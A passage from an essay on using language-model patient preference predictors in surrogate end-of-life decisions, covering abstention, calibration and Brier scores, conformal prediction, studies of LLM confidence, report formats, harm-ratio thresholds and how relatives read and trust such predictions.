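Elga's argument is a much weaker reason to hide the range from the family, since reporting a range doesn't require anyone to choose at random within it. Elga allows that two people with the same evidence might reasonably have different precise probabilities, so even on his view the range could represent the precise opinions that a sensible person might hold about Mr Brandt. A more practical worry is that a range that reflects the evidence may be too wide to help. A family told "between 38 and 80 per cent" learns little except that the evidence is weak.

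### Abstention

A system could also output no prediction, which is called *abstention*. This would at least partly address Marchegiani's complaint that a P4 gives an answer even when the patient's material contains nothing relevant.

Developers need a rule for when to abstain. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes one for language models. They take questions with known answers, record the model's confidence in each of its own answers, and look for the best threshold *t*. Below *t* the model abstains. The best threshold is the one with the lowest total of two kinds of error:

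E(*t*) = correct answers withheld + wrong answers given

These errors should not count equally when the question is whether someone would refuse CPR. If they did, the system would have no reason to abstain, even at 51 per cent. The likelier of two answers always has a probability of at least 50 per cent, so if the probabilities are accurate, giving it is never more likely to be an error than withholding it. Developers therefore have to decide how much worse a wrong prediction is than an abstention. If it is five times as bad, the system should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent confident, so it would abstain about Mr Brandt at 63 per cent.

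The hospital still has to either attempt or withhold CPR if his heart stops. If CPR is the default, abstaining would in practice lead to CPR, although the evidence slightly favours refusal. Abstaining also keeps the family from learning that the estimate is 63 per cent rather than 50, which might matter if they have other evidence.

Abstention is easier to defend when someone else can answer. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that filled in surveys on behalf of individual crowd workers. A twin answered only when its confidence exceeded 75 per cent, and otherwise passed the question to the worker. The twins answered 1,933 of 3,784 questions (51 per cent), and even on those they differed from the worker's answer by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. Mr Brandt can't answer the questions a predictor declines, so an abstention about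 him should at least include the reason. His sister could keep looking if the reason were "no relevant statements found", or find out which statement came later if it were "two statements that conflict".

### Reporting each reading separately

None of these formats suits a question that may have no answer. A probability of 50 per cent could mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that Mr Brandt would refuse on one acceptable reading of "if he had capacity" and accept on another.

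Suppose that he was depressed in his last year with capacity, and that he thought CPR worked far more often than it does. A system could make a separate prediction for each combination of mood and belief. These invented figures give the probability that he would refuse:

| | In the low mood of his last year | In his usual mood |
|---|---|---|
| With his own idea of his chances | 70% | 40% |
| Knowing his real chances | 85% | 60% |

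The system would report that refusal is more likely on three of the four readings, the exception being the one in which he is in his usual mood and mistaken about his chances. If the family agrees that the prediction should assume he knows the facts, only the bottom row applies. Refusal is more likely in both moods there, so no one has to decide which mood counts.

Averaging the four figures would be a mistake, because the readings are different questions and no further evidence could show that one of them was the true one. The fact that three of the four readings point to refusal also doesn't mean there is a 75 per cent chance of refusal, since anyone could change that fraction by dividing one reading into two. A set of probabilities is different, because more evidence about the remark could narrow Mr Brandt's range of 49 to 74 per cent.

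One weakness is that whoever chooses the readings can influence the result. It would help to list the readings before seeing any predictions and to explain why each one belongs. Earp and colleagues, for example, would exclude a reading in which a patient's morbid fear of needles decides her treatment. If a fully specified reading still has no answer, the system should report "no single answer", because neither a probability nor an abstention conveys that.

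### Calibration and the Brier score

A system that reports probabilities can be wrong about them as well as about the patients. *Calibration* means that, of the cases given probability *p*, a fraction *p* turn out true:

P(refuses, given a prediction of *p*) = *p*

If a calibrated system gives each of 100 patients a 63 per cent probability of refusing, about 63 of them would refuse. Researchers can check the calibration only on people who still have capacity.

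The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, define it by sorting predictions into bins according to confidence, for example all those between 60 and 70 per cent. In each bin *m*, they compare the share of correct predictions with the average confidence:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ ÷ *N*) × |share correctₘ − average confidenceₘ|

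Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in the bin and *N* is the total. A perfectly calibrated system scores zero. The score depends partly on how researchers choose the bins.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if the person refuses and 0 if they accept:

Brier score = (1 ÷ *n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

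Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. As ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, explain, the score rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance of refusal is *q*, then the expected score for predicting *p* is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For patients whose true chance of refusing is 63 per cent, the average score is 0.233 for a prediction of 63 per cent, 0.25 for a prediction of 50 per cent, and 0.37 for a prediction of certain refusal.

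A system can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for distinguishing one patient from another, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also notes. Suppose again that 35 per cent of people would refuse CPR, and that 40 per cent of refusers and 10 per cent of accepters have made a remark like Mr Brandt's. One program gives everybody a 35 per cent chance of refusing. Another gives 68 per cent to people who made the remark and 26 per cent to everyone else. Both are calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.199 against 0.228.

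The *Brier skill score*, used in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), measures the improvement over a forecaster who always predicts the base rate. The program that uses the remark improves on that forecaster by about 13 per cent. Studies of preference predictors should report this score, because a predictor that relies only on how common each preference is would score zero.

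Good calibration across all patients can also hide errors about particular groups. Suppose the system predicts a 63 per cent chance of refusal for a set of patients, half of whom are religious. If 45 per cent of the religious patients and 81 per cent of the others would refuse, the overall rate is 63 per cent and the system looks perfectly calibrated. Yet its prediction is 18 points too high for the religious patients and 18 points too low for the others. A good overall score is therefore only weak evidence that the system fits Mr Brandt.

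### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that gives a list of possible answers instead of a probability. For a yes/no question, the list can be "refuse", "accept" or "both". The method works with almost any predictor, and developers choose in advance how often the list should include the true answer. For a 90 per cent guarantee, they could proceed like this:

1. They recruit 99 people with capacity who were not involved in training the predictor, and record whether each would refuse CPR.
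2. They run the predictor on each person and calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that it gave to the person's actual answer. A high score means that the predictor found the answer surprising.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that this score is 0.70.
4. For a new patient, they list every answer with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning every answer that the predictor gives a probability of at least 30 per cent.

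For Mr Brandt, the predictor assigns a probability of 63 per cent to refusal and 37 per cent to acceptance, so the list contains both options. For a patient with an 85 per cent probability of refusing, the list contains only "refuse". If the 90th score were below 0.5, some patients would get an empty list, which developers would have to treat as an abstention.

The guarantee depends on the new patient being, in effect, one more person drawn at random from the same group. His score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being in the first 90. This is true even if the predictor is poor, though a poor predictor will give "both" as its result more often.

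"Both" always includes the true answer, so the guarantee doesn't mean that 90 per cent of single answers are right. If 60 patients out of 100 get "both", the method can meet its 90 per cent target while being wrong about 10 of the other 40. A family told "refuse" would then face a one-in-four chance of error. "Both" means only that the predictor can't rule out either answer, so it isn't evidence that the patient's preference is indeterminate.

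The guarantee fails if patients differ from the volunteers used to set the threshold. The volunteers would have capacity, and would probably be healthier and more willing to discuss CPR than the average patient. Suppose the true answer gets a probability below 30 per cent for 10 per cent of volunteers but for 25 per cent of real patients. The lists would then include the true answer for only 75 per cent of patients, and nobody would notice. Statisticians can give more weight to the volunteers who most resemble patients, but this corrects only for recorded differences.

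Researchers have also used conformal methods to decide when a language model should abstain (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2024, cited in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026). The same condition would apply to a P4. If developers set its threshold using volunteers' answers, the guarantee would cover other people like those volunteers, and Mr Brandt may not be like them.

### Is a language model's confidence calibrated?

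To measure a language model's confidence, researchers can ask it to state a number or use its *token probabilities*, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or symbol. Most tests of these methods use questions with known answers.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence in their answers and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people.

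One of their tests resembles preference prediction because the models had to forecast something about an individual from very little information. Given a person's sex and a minimum age, each model guessed the age at which the person would die and stated its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables supplied the true probability. For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the true probability was 9.6 per cent. Across all margins, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 53.5 per cent confidence and 54.2 per cent accuracy. The other models averaged 66.5 per cent confidence and 52.8 per cent accuracy. The two groups were almost equally accurate and differed mainly in how well they estimated their chances of being right.

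Some newer models do well on factual questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence. Some of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the models mostly stated 25 per cent, the correct figure for a blind guess among four options, although they guessed right more often than that. So current models can state low confidence when a question is obviously unanswerable. This is harder with a question about Mr Brandt, because his sister's remark makes a confident answer look reasonable.

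Other studies suggest that a model's stated confidence often measures something other than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one set of factual questions, Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence scored about 0.55. It scored about 0.75 at separating the questions the model would answer from those on which it would abstain. A P4's stated confidence might therefore show how firmly it will stick to a prediction but little about whether the prediction is right.

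*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user but as high as 60 per cent when it was attributed to the model. Developers could try presenting a P4's prediction to a second copy of the model as somebody else's guess, though nobody has shown that this works for treatment preferences. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), the subject and the conversation also strongly bias the uncertainty models express. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that good calibration in general tests may not carry over to specialised fields.

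The most relevant study, *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026), compares models' confidence with what particular people did. It uses data from RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site whose readers can like or dislike each other's comments. The researchers gave two small language models 3 to 72 of a reader's earlier reactions and had them predict the next one. The test covered 13,759 reactions by 783 readers. For comparison, the researchers also used a simple rule that took the share of likes among a reader's earlier reactions as the probability that the next would be a like.

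| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own past rate | 59.0% | 0.248 | 0.064 |
| Smaller model | 49.1% | 0.281 | 0.165 |
| Larger model | 53.6% | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| Larger model after fine-tuning | 75.8% | 0.162 | 0.006 |

Before fine-tuning, the larger model's average confidence was 75 per cent when it was right and 72 per cent when it was wrong, so its confidence was almost no help in spotting its errors. It was more accurate than the smaller model but worse calibrated. Both models had worse Brier scores than they would have had by answering 50 per cent every time. Always predicting "like" would probably have been right slightly more often than the simple rule, since 61 per cent of all the reactions in the data were likes.

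Fine-tuning almost eliminated the calibration error. Schwager and colleagues trained the model on 57,185 reactions by 3,247 readers, then tested it on different readers. They studied only one family of models and one website, and most of the comments were in a language with little training text, so the improvement may differ in size on other tasks.

This fine-tuning differs from the kind that Earp and colleagues propose for a P4. The Luxembourgish model learned from thousands of people's recorded answers and later had to predict answers to the same kind of question. A model could learn from Mr Brandt's emails how he writes, but they contain no series of treatment decisions from which it could learn how often its predictions are wrong. To calibrate a P4, developers would need treatment choices and the same sort of personal material from many other people, and they would still be calibrating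 it to people who could answer questions about their treatment.

They would also need access to the probabilities. A commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, predicted 68.7 per cent of the reactions without fine-tuning, but Schwager and colleagues could not measure its calibration because Google doesn't provide the model's token probabilities through the standard interface. A hospital could get the probabilities by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. This would also keep the patient's messages private, as Earp and colleagues point out.

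However, open-weight models may be worse than closed ones at handling preferences that have changed. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether eight models chose appropriately between acting on a user's preference, hedging and asking for confirmation. The gap between closed and open-weight models, apparently in favour of the closed ones, was 4.2 percentage points for established preferences, 16.9 for uncertain ones and 25.3 for revised ones. If Mr Brandt had told someone last winter that he no longer meant what he had said about his heart, a model that missed the revision would still count his old remark as evidence of refusal.

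Developers could test how a P4 uses such evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compares a model's confidence after it receives advice with the confidence that probability theory requires, given its earlier confidence and the adviser's accuracy. Developers could similarly give a P4 the base rate of 35 per cent and the likelihood ratio of 4, and check whether its answer is close to 68 per cent. They could then add the 85 per cent chance of persistence, or report the same remark twice from the same witness. Repeating the remark should leave the answer almost unchanged.

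## Reporting a prediction to the people who decide

Mr Brandt's sister and his doctors have to decide about CPR before his heart stops. They have one remembered remark, a survey of older people, and a calculated 63 per cent chance that he would refuse it, with a plausible range of 49 to 74 per cent. How software presents this could affect their decision.

### Four outputs for one patient

| Output | What his sister would read | What she would learn | What she would miss |
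|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "He would refuse CPR." | Which answer is likelier | The 37 per cent chance that it is wrong, and that it depends on her own memory |
| Probability with a range | "63 per cent likely to refuse (range 49 to 74)." | How uncertain the prediction is | Where the figures come from, and whether she could improve them |
| Quoted evidence | "If my heart stops, leave it alone." Autumn 2024, after a neighbour's resuscitation. | What he apparently said, and when | That most people his age want CPR, and that some of them say such things |
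| Insufficient evidence | "No prediction. The only evidence is one unconfirmed remark." | That the remark can't settle the question | That refusal is still somewhat likelier |

A verdict alone is the least useful way to report a prediction, because it would read the same whether the predicted probability was 51 or 99 per cent. Marchegiani concedes that a single answer might spare a family some distress and that her retriever's list of quotations could leave them undecided. She regards the lack of a single answer as a strength, because the family has to consider the evidence on both sides.

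In Mr Brandt's case, though, the retriever would show his sister one quotation against CPR and none for it, and she might reasonably think the matter settled. The evidence that he would accept CPR is the survey, which no search of his own words would find, so a list of quotations needs a base rate beside it.

### A sample report

A longer report could combine the four. This one uses the invented figures from the earlier calculation.

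| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Would Mr Brandt refuse CPR in his present condition if he had capacity? |
| Estimate | Of 100 people with this evidence, about 63 would refuse and 37 would accept. |
| Range | 49 to 74 per cent likely to refuse, depending on how reliable the remark is. |
| Evidence from him | "If my heart stops, leave it alone." His sister reported this on 5 October 2026. She places the conversation in autumn 2024. No other witness yet. |
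| Population data | About 35 per cent of older Swiss adults would refuse, according to a survey published in 2023. Without the remark, the estimate would be 35 per cent. |
| Searches that found nothing | Advance directives, hospital records, text messages since 2020. |
| What would change the estimate | If he was joking, it returns to 35 per cent. The neighbour's account of the conversation could move it to either end of the range. A later remark could move it further. |
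| Limits | The estimate doesn't correct for any mistaken belief he had about how often CPR works. Nobody has tested the method on patients who lack capacity. |
| Status | This is a prediction. Mr Brandt has not refused CPR. |

The sample gives the estimate with and without the remark because a single percentage for "the share based on population data" would be misleading. The survey favours acceptance and the remark favours refusal, so their contributions can't be added into one total. The weight of the remark also depends on how often other people make similar remarks.

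His sister should also know that the estimate already includes the remark she remembers. If she reads "63 per cent" as independent support for her memory, she counts the remark twice. Multiplying the odds by 4 again would raise the estimate to 87 per cent.

Staff responding to a cardiac arrest have no time to read the report, so the family and doctors would need to discuss it in advance. The chart would then show the order they agreed on.

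### Writing in the patient's voice

A P4 fine-tuned on Mr Brandt's messages could phrase its prediction as he would have. Earp and colleagues' original proposal doesn't specify a format, but Marchegiani thinks one plausible design would imitate the patient. One of her examples is "Please keep me alive, I'm scared of dying."

She expects relatives who recognise the style to find this deeply unsettling. Their emotion makes any real evidence in the patient's material harder to judge. If there is no such evidence, the familiar style suggests a wish that he never expressed.

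Writing a prediction in Mr Brandt's voice can make it seem better supported than it is. A model that has learned his style will sound like him whether it predicts refusal or acceptance, so the resemblance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either. His sister may still find it convincing, because until now messages that sounded like him came from him. Uncertainty is also hard to express in the first person, because people don't describe themselves as 63 per cent likely to refuse.

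Imitating the patient's voice might keep the family thinking about his outlook instead of their own. Real quotations can do that too, and they are also evidence. Marchegiani notes that a second model could put the prediction into neutral language, which would solve the problem of imitation but not answer her main objection to the P4. A sensible rule would be to print "I" only in sentences that the patient wrote or that a named witness reports him saying.

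### How sure is sure enough?

Even a well-presented probability doesn't determine what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the patient wants the treatment, *h*₁ the harm of giving it to someone who doesn't want it, and *h*₂ the harm of withholding it from someone who does. Treating has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *h*₁, and withholding has an expected harm of *p* × *h*₂. Treating is therefore the less harmful option when:

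*p* > *h*₁ ÷ (*h*₁ + *h*₂)

The rule adapts Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. *The threshold model revisited* explains the model, and *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If we replace "has the disease" with "wants the treatment", *B* with *h*₂ and *H* with *h*₁, we get the rule's formula.

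If wrongly withholding CPR is nine times as bad as wrongly attempting it, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Staff should then withhold CPR only if they are more than 90 per cent confident that the patient would refuse, which is roughly as cautious as judges are when they require "clear and convincing" evidence. Mr Brandt has a 37 per cent chance of wanting CPR, so staff should attempt it, even though he would probably refuse. Even at the top of the range, his chance of refusing is only 74 per cent.

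His sister may not know whether the right ratio of harms is nine or five, but she could ask at what ratio the decision would change. At a 63 per cent chance of refusal, withholding is better only if *h*₂ is less than 63 ÷ 37, or 1.7, times *h*₁. Across the range of 49 to 74 per cent, that threshold ranges from about 1 to 2.8. If she is sure that wrongly withholding CPR is at least three times as bad as wrongly attempting it, then attempting it is better across the whole range, and she doesn't need a more precise prediction or ratio.

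The harms also depend on the prognosis. If CPR has a 10 per cent chance of saving Mr Brandt, withholding it when he wants it deprives him of that chance. Someone who judges this loss nine times as bad as an unwanted attempt is implicitly judging the loss of his life to be about 90 times as bad as an unwanted attempt.

The harms also aren't always independent of the evidence. *The threshold model revisited* separates cases where probabilities and utilities are independent from cases where they aren't. A man who said for years that he dreaded resuscitation is more likely to refuse it and likely to be worse off if he gets it, so his statements should affect *h*₁ as well as *p*.

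### Who should set the weights?

If a developer builds the ratio of harms into the software, its output includes a moral judgment that nobody at the bedside can see. The system should report the probability separately, so the people deciding can weigh the harms themselves or apply the weights the law requires.

In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) argues that doctors choosing for a patient should defer to the patient's attitude to risk as well as to his view of the possible outcomes. Makins thinks the usual reasons for following a patient's values, respect for his autonomy and concern for his well-being, also apply to his attitude to risk. He makes an exception for risk attitudes that the patient himself rejects, as when a habitual gambler wishes he were more careful.

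This seems right in principle, and it suggests that the patient's own view of the two errors should come first. But a family that doesn't know whether Mr Brandt would want CPR probably doesn't know which error he would prefer either. People who still have capacity could answer that question directly, and it may be easier than saying what they would want in twenty different illnesses.

Some patients never said how certain a prediction of their wishes must be before others act on it. For them, there is a good case for setting the threshold by a public rule, like the courts' standards of proof, because relatives may be exhausted or unable to let go, and a hospital may have a financial interest in the result.

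### The value of waiting

The threshold rule assumes that the choice is final, but some choices can be reversed. On one set of assumptions, Mrs Lind's directive gave an 83 per cent probability that she would refuse a ventilator. Suppose that wrongly withholding it is three times as bad as keeping her on it for ten unwanted days. Under the rule, her doctors need to be more than 75 per cent confident that she would refuse before they withhold it, so 83 per cent is enough.

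They could also start the ventilator and stop it after two days if necessary, while her daughter looks for better evidence. If ten unwanted days count as 1 unit of harm and two as 0.2, the expected harms are:

- 0.17 × 3 = 0.51 for withholding the ventilator now
- 0.83 × 1 = 0.83 for the full ten days
- 0.83 × 0.2 = 0.17 for two days, if the daughter's enquiries settle the question

Waiting is by far the best option if the enquiries succeed. If they might fail, and the doctors would then stop the ventilator, waiting is still better than withholding it as long as the chance of success is above about one in three. If there are no more people to ask or records to read, waiting would only add two days of probably unwanted treatment.

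The calculation treats stopping a ventilator as no harder than never starting it, but many families would disagree. Agreeing on a review date at the start would help prevent a two-day trial from becoming permanent. CPR can't be tried for a set period in this way, but Mr Brandt's sister can still phone the neighbour today.

### What surrogates and clinicians think

Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Twenty-one would support using a patient preference predictor (PPP) if it made surrogates more accurate. Ten of the 21 rated the idea at least 8 out of 10. The other 11 rated it between 5 and 7, which the researchers counted as moderate support, although a 5 shows little enthusiasm.

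Supporters liked having a starting point and a reminder that the decision should follow the patient's wishes. Some thought a prediction would make surrogates feel less alone. Five people worried that a hospital might use predictions to deny expensive care, and one worried about bias against minority groups.

The only reason the abstract gives for five participants' opposition to predictors is that they decided according to the patient's best interests, but the results section attributes a similar view to only two of them. The participants were a convenience sample of English speakers recruited in cities, and they judged the idea of a predictor without having seen a prediction about their own relative.

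Twenty-four of the 26 thought the surrogate should decide whether and how to use a PPP. Howard and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which most patients preferred the more accurate method even if it was more stressful for their families. They suggest that directives could record how a person wants others to decide, including whether to use a predictor. The question about which mistake the person would rather risk would fit well on the same form.

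Some surrogates said they wouldn't need a PPP because they already knew what the patient wanted. They may be wrong, and a prediction that contradicted them could prevent a mistake. But Howard and colleagues point out that confidence probably protects surrogates from distress, so even an accurate prediction might make the decision harder to live with.

Clinicians may be receptive too. *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation* (Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues, 2022) reports considerable openness to AI support among staff interviewed at a university hospital. The interviews also suggested that clinicians often know too little about patients' preferences, have too little time, and let personal bias influence their decisions.

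### How relatives read a forecast

Most of the relevant research concerns forecasts of survival. According to The Hospitalist's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill*, Lucas Zier and colleagues found that surrogates interpreted good news accurately but consistently read grim forecasts as more hopeful than they were. A relative who reads "5 per cent chance of survival" may therefore believe the chance is higher.

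Indirect language makes this worse. In *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis*, an online randomised trial, relatives of people with chronic lung disease watched or read an intensive care doctor's answer about what was most likely to happen. They thought the doctor was more optimistic when the answer was indirect or turned to the patient's goals. Whichever answer they were given, about three-quarters were more hopeful than they thought the doctor was.

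Relatives can understand a forecast and still not believe it. *Divergent views on prognosis between doctors and surrogate decision makers* describes a study, led by Douglas White, that measured misunderstanding and disagreement separately. Clearer wording can reduce misunderstanding, but it won't remove disagreement. When the prediction is about a preference, relatives may also be justified in disagreeing, because a sister can know things about her brother that aren't in the program's data. Anyone testing a report should therefore ask readers both what probability it gave and what they think the probability is.

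People may also judge a risk of "1 in 50" to be higher than one of "2 per cent". The review *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke* adds that surrogates' skill with numbers affects how they interpret a prognosis. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, the framing of the question affected how well surrogates predicted deaths in hospital. The sample report therefore gives counts of both refusers and accepters, though nobody has shown that this format works best for preferences.

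A conversation may help some readers more than others. *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU* examined 137 family meetings and found no significant association overall between shared decision-making, in which doctors and relatives work through the options together, and less misunderstanding. It did find a significant association among surrogates who had seriously misunderstood the prognosis beforehand. A doctor could start by asking Mr Brandt's sister to explain the estimate in her own words, and spend longer on it if she has misread it.

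### Too much trust or too little

People sometimes follow automated advice even when they have good reason to doubt it, a tendency known as *automation bias*. The closest evidence about surrogates suggests the opposite tendency. I.M. Matters' *Decision aid did not help surrogates, clinicians agree on treatment goals* (2019) reports a randomised trial in 13 intensive care units of a web-based aid for families of patients on extended life support. The aid suggested a treatment goal based on the surrogates' own reports of the patient's values, and nearly all of them chose a more aggressive goal than it suggested.

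These surrogates didn't defer to the software. They may have been too hopeful about the prognosis, or the aid may have left out something that mattered to the patient. Their reaction is also a limited guide to how they would treat a P4, since they knew the aid relied on their own answers. They might see a program said to be trained on years of the patient's messages as a better guide to his wishes than their own judgment.

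Clinicians can also fail to use information about a patient's values. *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke* describes a study in which clinicians made recommendations about invented patients. Their recommendations were similar whether or not they had received the family's account of the patient's values.

Howard and colleagues suggest using the prediction as a "soft default", meaning that doctors propose what it favours and do it unless the surrogate objects. This could relieve a surrogate who has no idea what the patient would want. But defaults on directive forms changed what many patients chose for themselves, and a tired relative may be at least as easy to influence. The more likely answer is also the wrong basis for a default. Given a 63 per cent chance that Mr Brandt would refuse CPR, doctors would propose withholding it, whereas the threshold rule with a ratio of nine favours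 attempting it.

Researchers could measure over-reliance and under-reliance with volunteers who still have capacity. Each volunteer's surrogate would predict the volunteer's choice, then see a prediction that the researchers knew to be right or wrong, then answer again. Over-reliance would be the share of right answers that surrogates abandon after seeing a wrong prediction, and under-reliance would be the share of wrong answers that they keep after seeing a right one. Hospitals could copy the first step by asking relatives for their own view before showing them the software's prediction.

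### One input or a binding answer?

In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (2024), Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues worry that an accurate P4 would be hard to disregard. They describe Ms P, who has been on a ventilator for almost a week and whose kidneys are failing. Her children don't believe dialysis would help her, but the P4 predicts she would want it, perhaps because of Facebook posts from three years ago. The children know she liked to seem happy to her friends, and they may have watched her decline since then.

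Their argument has three steps:

1. Courts put substituted judgment ahead of best interests when there is evidence of what the patient would choose.
2. An accurate P4 might look like the best possible form of substituted judgment.
3. Doctors and relatives might therefore feel bound by its prediction, morally or legally, and unable to act on their own view of what is good for the patient.

They add that people facing a painful choice are attracted to a direct, numerical answer, so families might treat it as decisive even if no law required them to.

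Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues expect the reply that a P4 would be voluntary and only one source among several, and Earp and colleagues do present it that way. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also argues that predictions should be one component of the decision. But it claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, which is hard to reconcile with their average accuracy of 68 per cent. That claim could encourage the excessive trust in software that critics fear.

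Calling the prediction voluntary won't be enough if doctors expect to have to defend ignoring it. The legal worry seems weaker than the psychological one, at least in the United States. Judges there have rejected sincere testimony from close relatives because it was too general, so they would be unlikely to treat a language model's probability as the patient's decision. A hospital could reduce the psychological pressure by recording the family's reasons in the same place as the prediction, and by requiring no more justification for departing from it than for following it. It could also address the fear about expensive care by keeping predictions away from insurers and anyone else who decides what to pay for.

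### Predictions within best-interests decisions

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors for best-interests decisions instead. They argue that predictors could make these decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster, even if one grants a very strong version of the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information. Such decisions are common in intensive care, so the benefit could be considerable. They also call this use a "safe harbour", in which developers could settle the technical questions with less controversy.

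The proposal suits a patient nobody knows anything about. If the standard is what a reasonable person would prefer, a good survey of people's preferences is directly relevant, and a doctor's impression is a poor substitute. Sharadin's objection has much less force here, because nobody would be claiming that the survey shows what this patient thought.

How far preferences can guide best interests depends on how the two are related, and Makins distinguishes two views. On the first, well-being consists in getting what one prefers, so the patient's own preferences matter, and these may differ from the majority's. On the second, preferences are merely good evidence of what is good for a person. A survey of healthy people is then weak evidence about life with a severe disability, because healthy people tend to expect such a life to be worse than disabled people report it to be.

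A doctor who is not allowed to use a PPP for substituted judgment could also relabel the same figures as best-interests evidence and reach the same decision. To make the difference between the two uses clear, the first line of a report for a best-interests decision would have to state the question as "What do people in this condition generally want?", and the entry for evidence from the patient should read "none".
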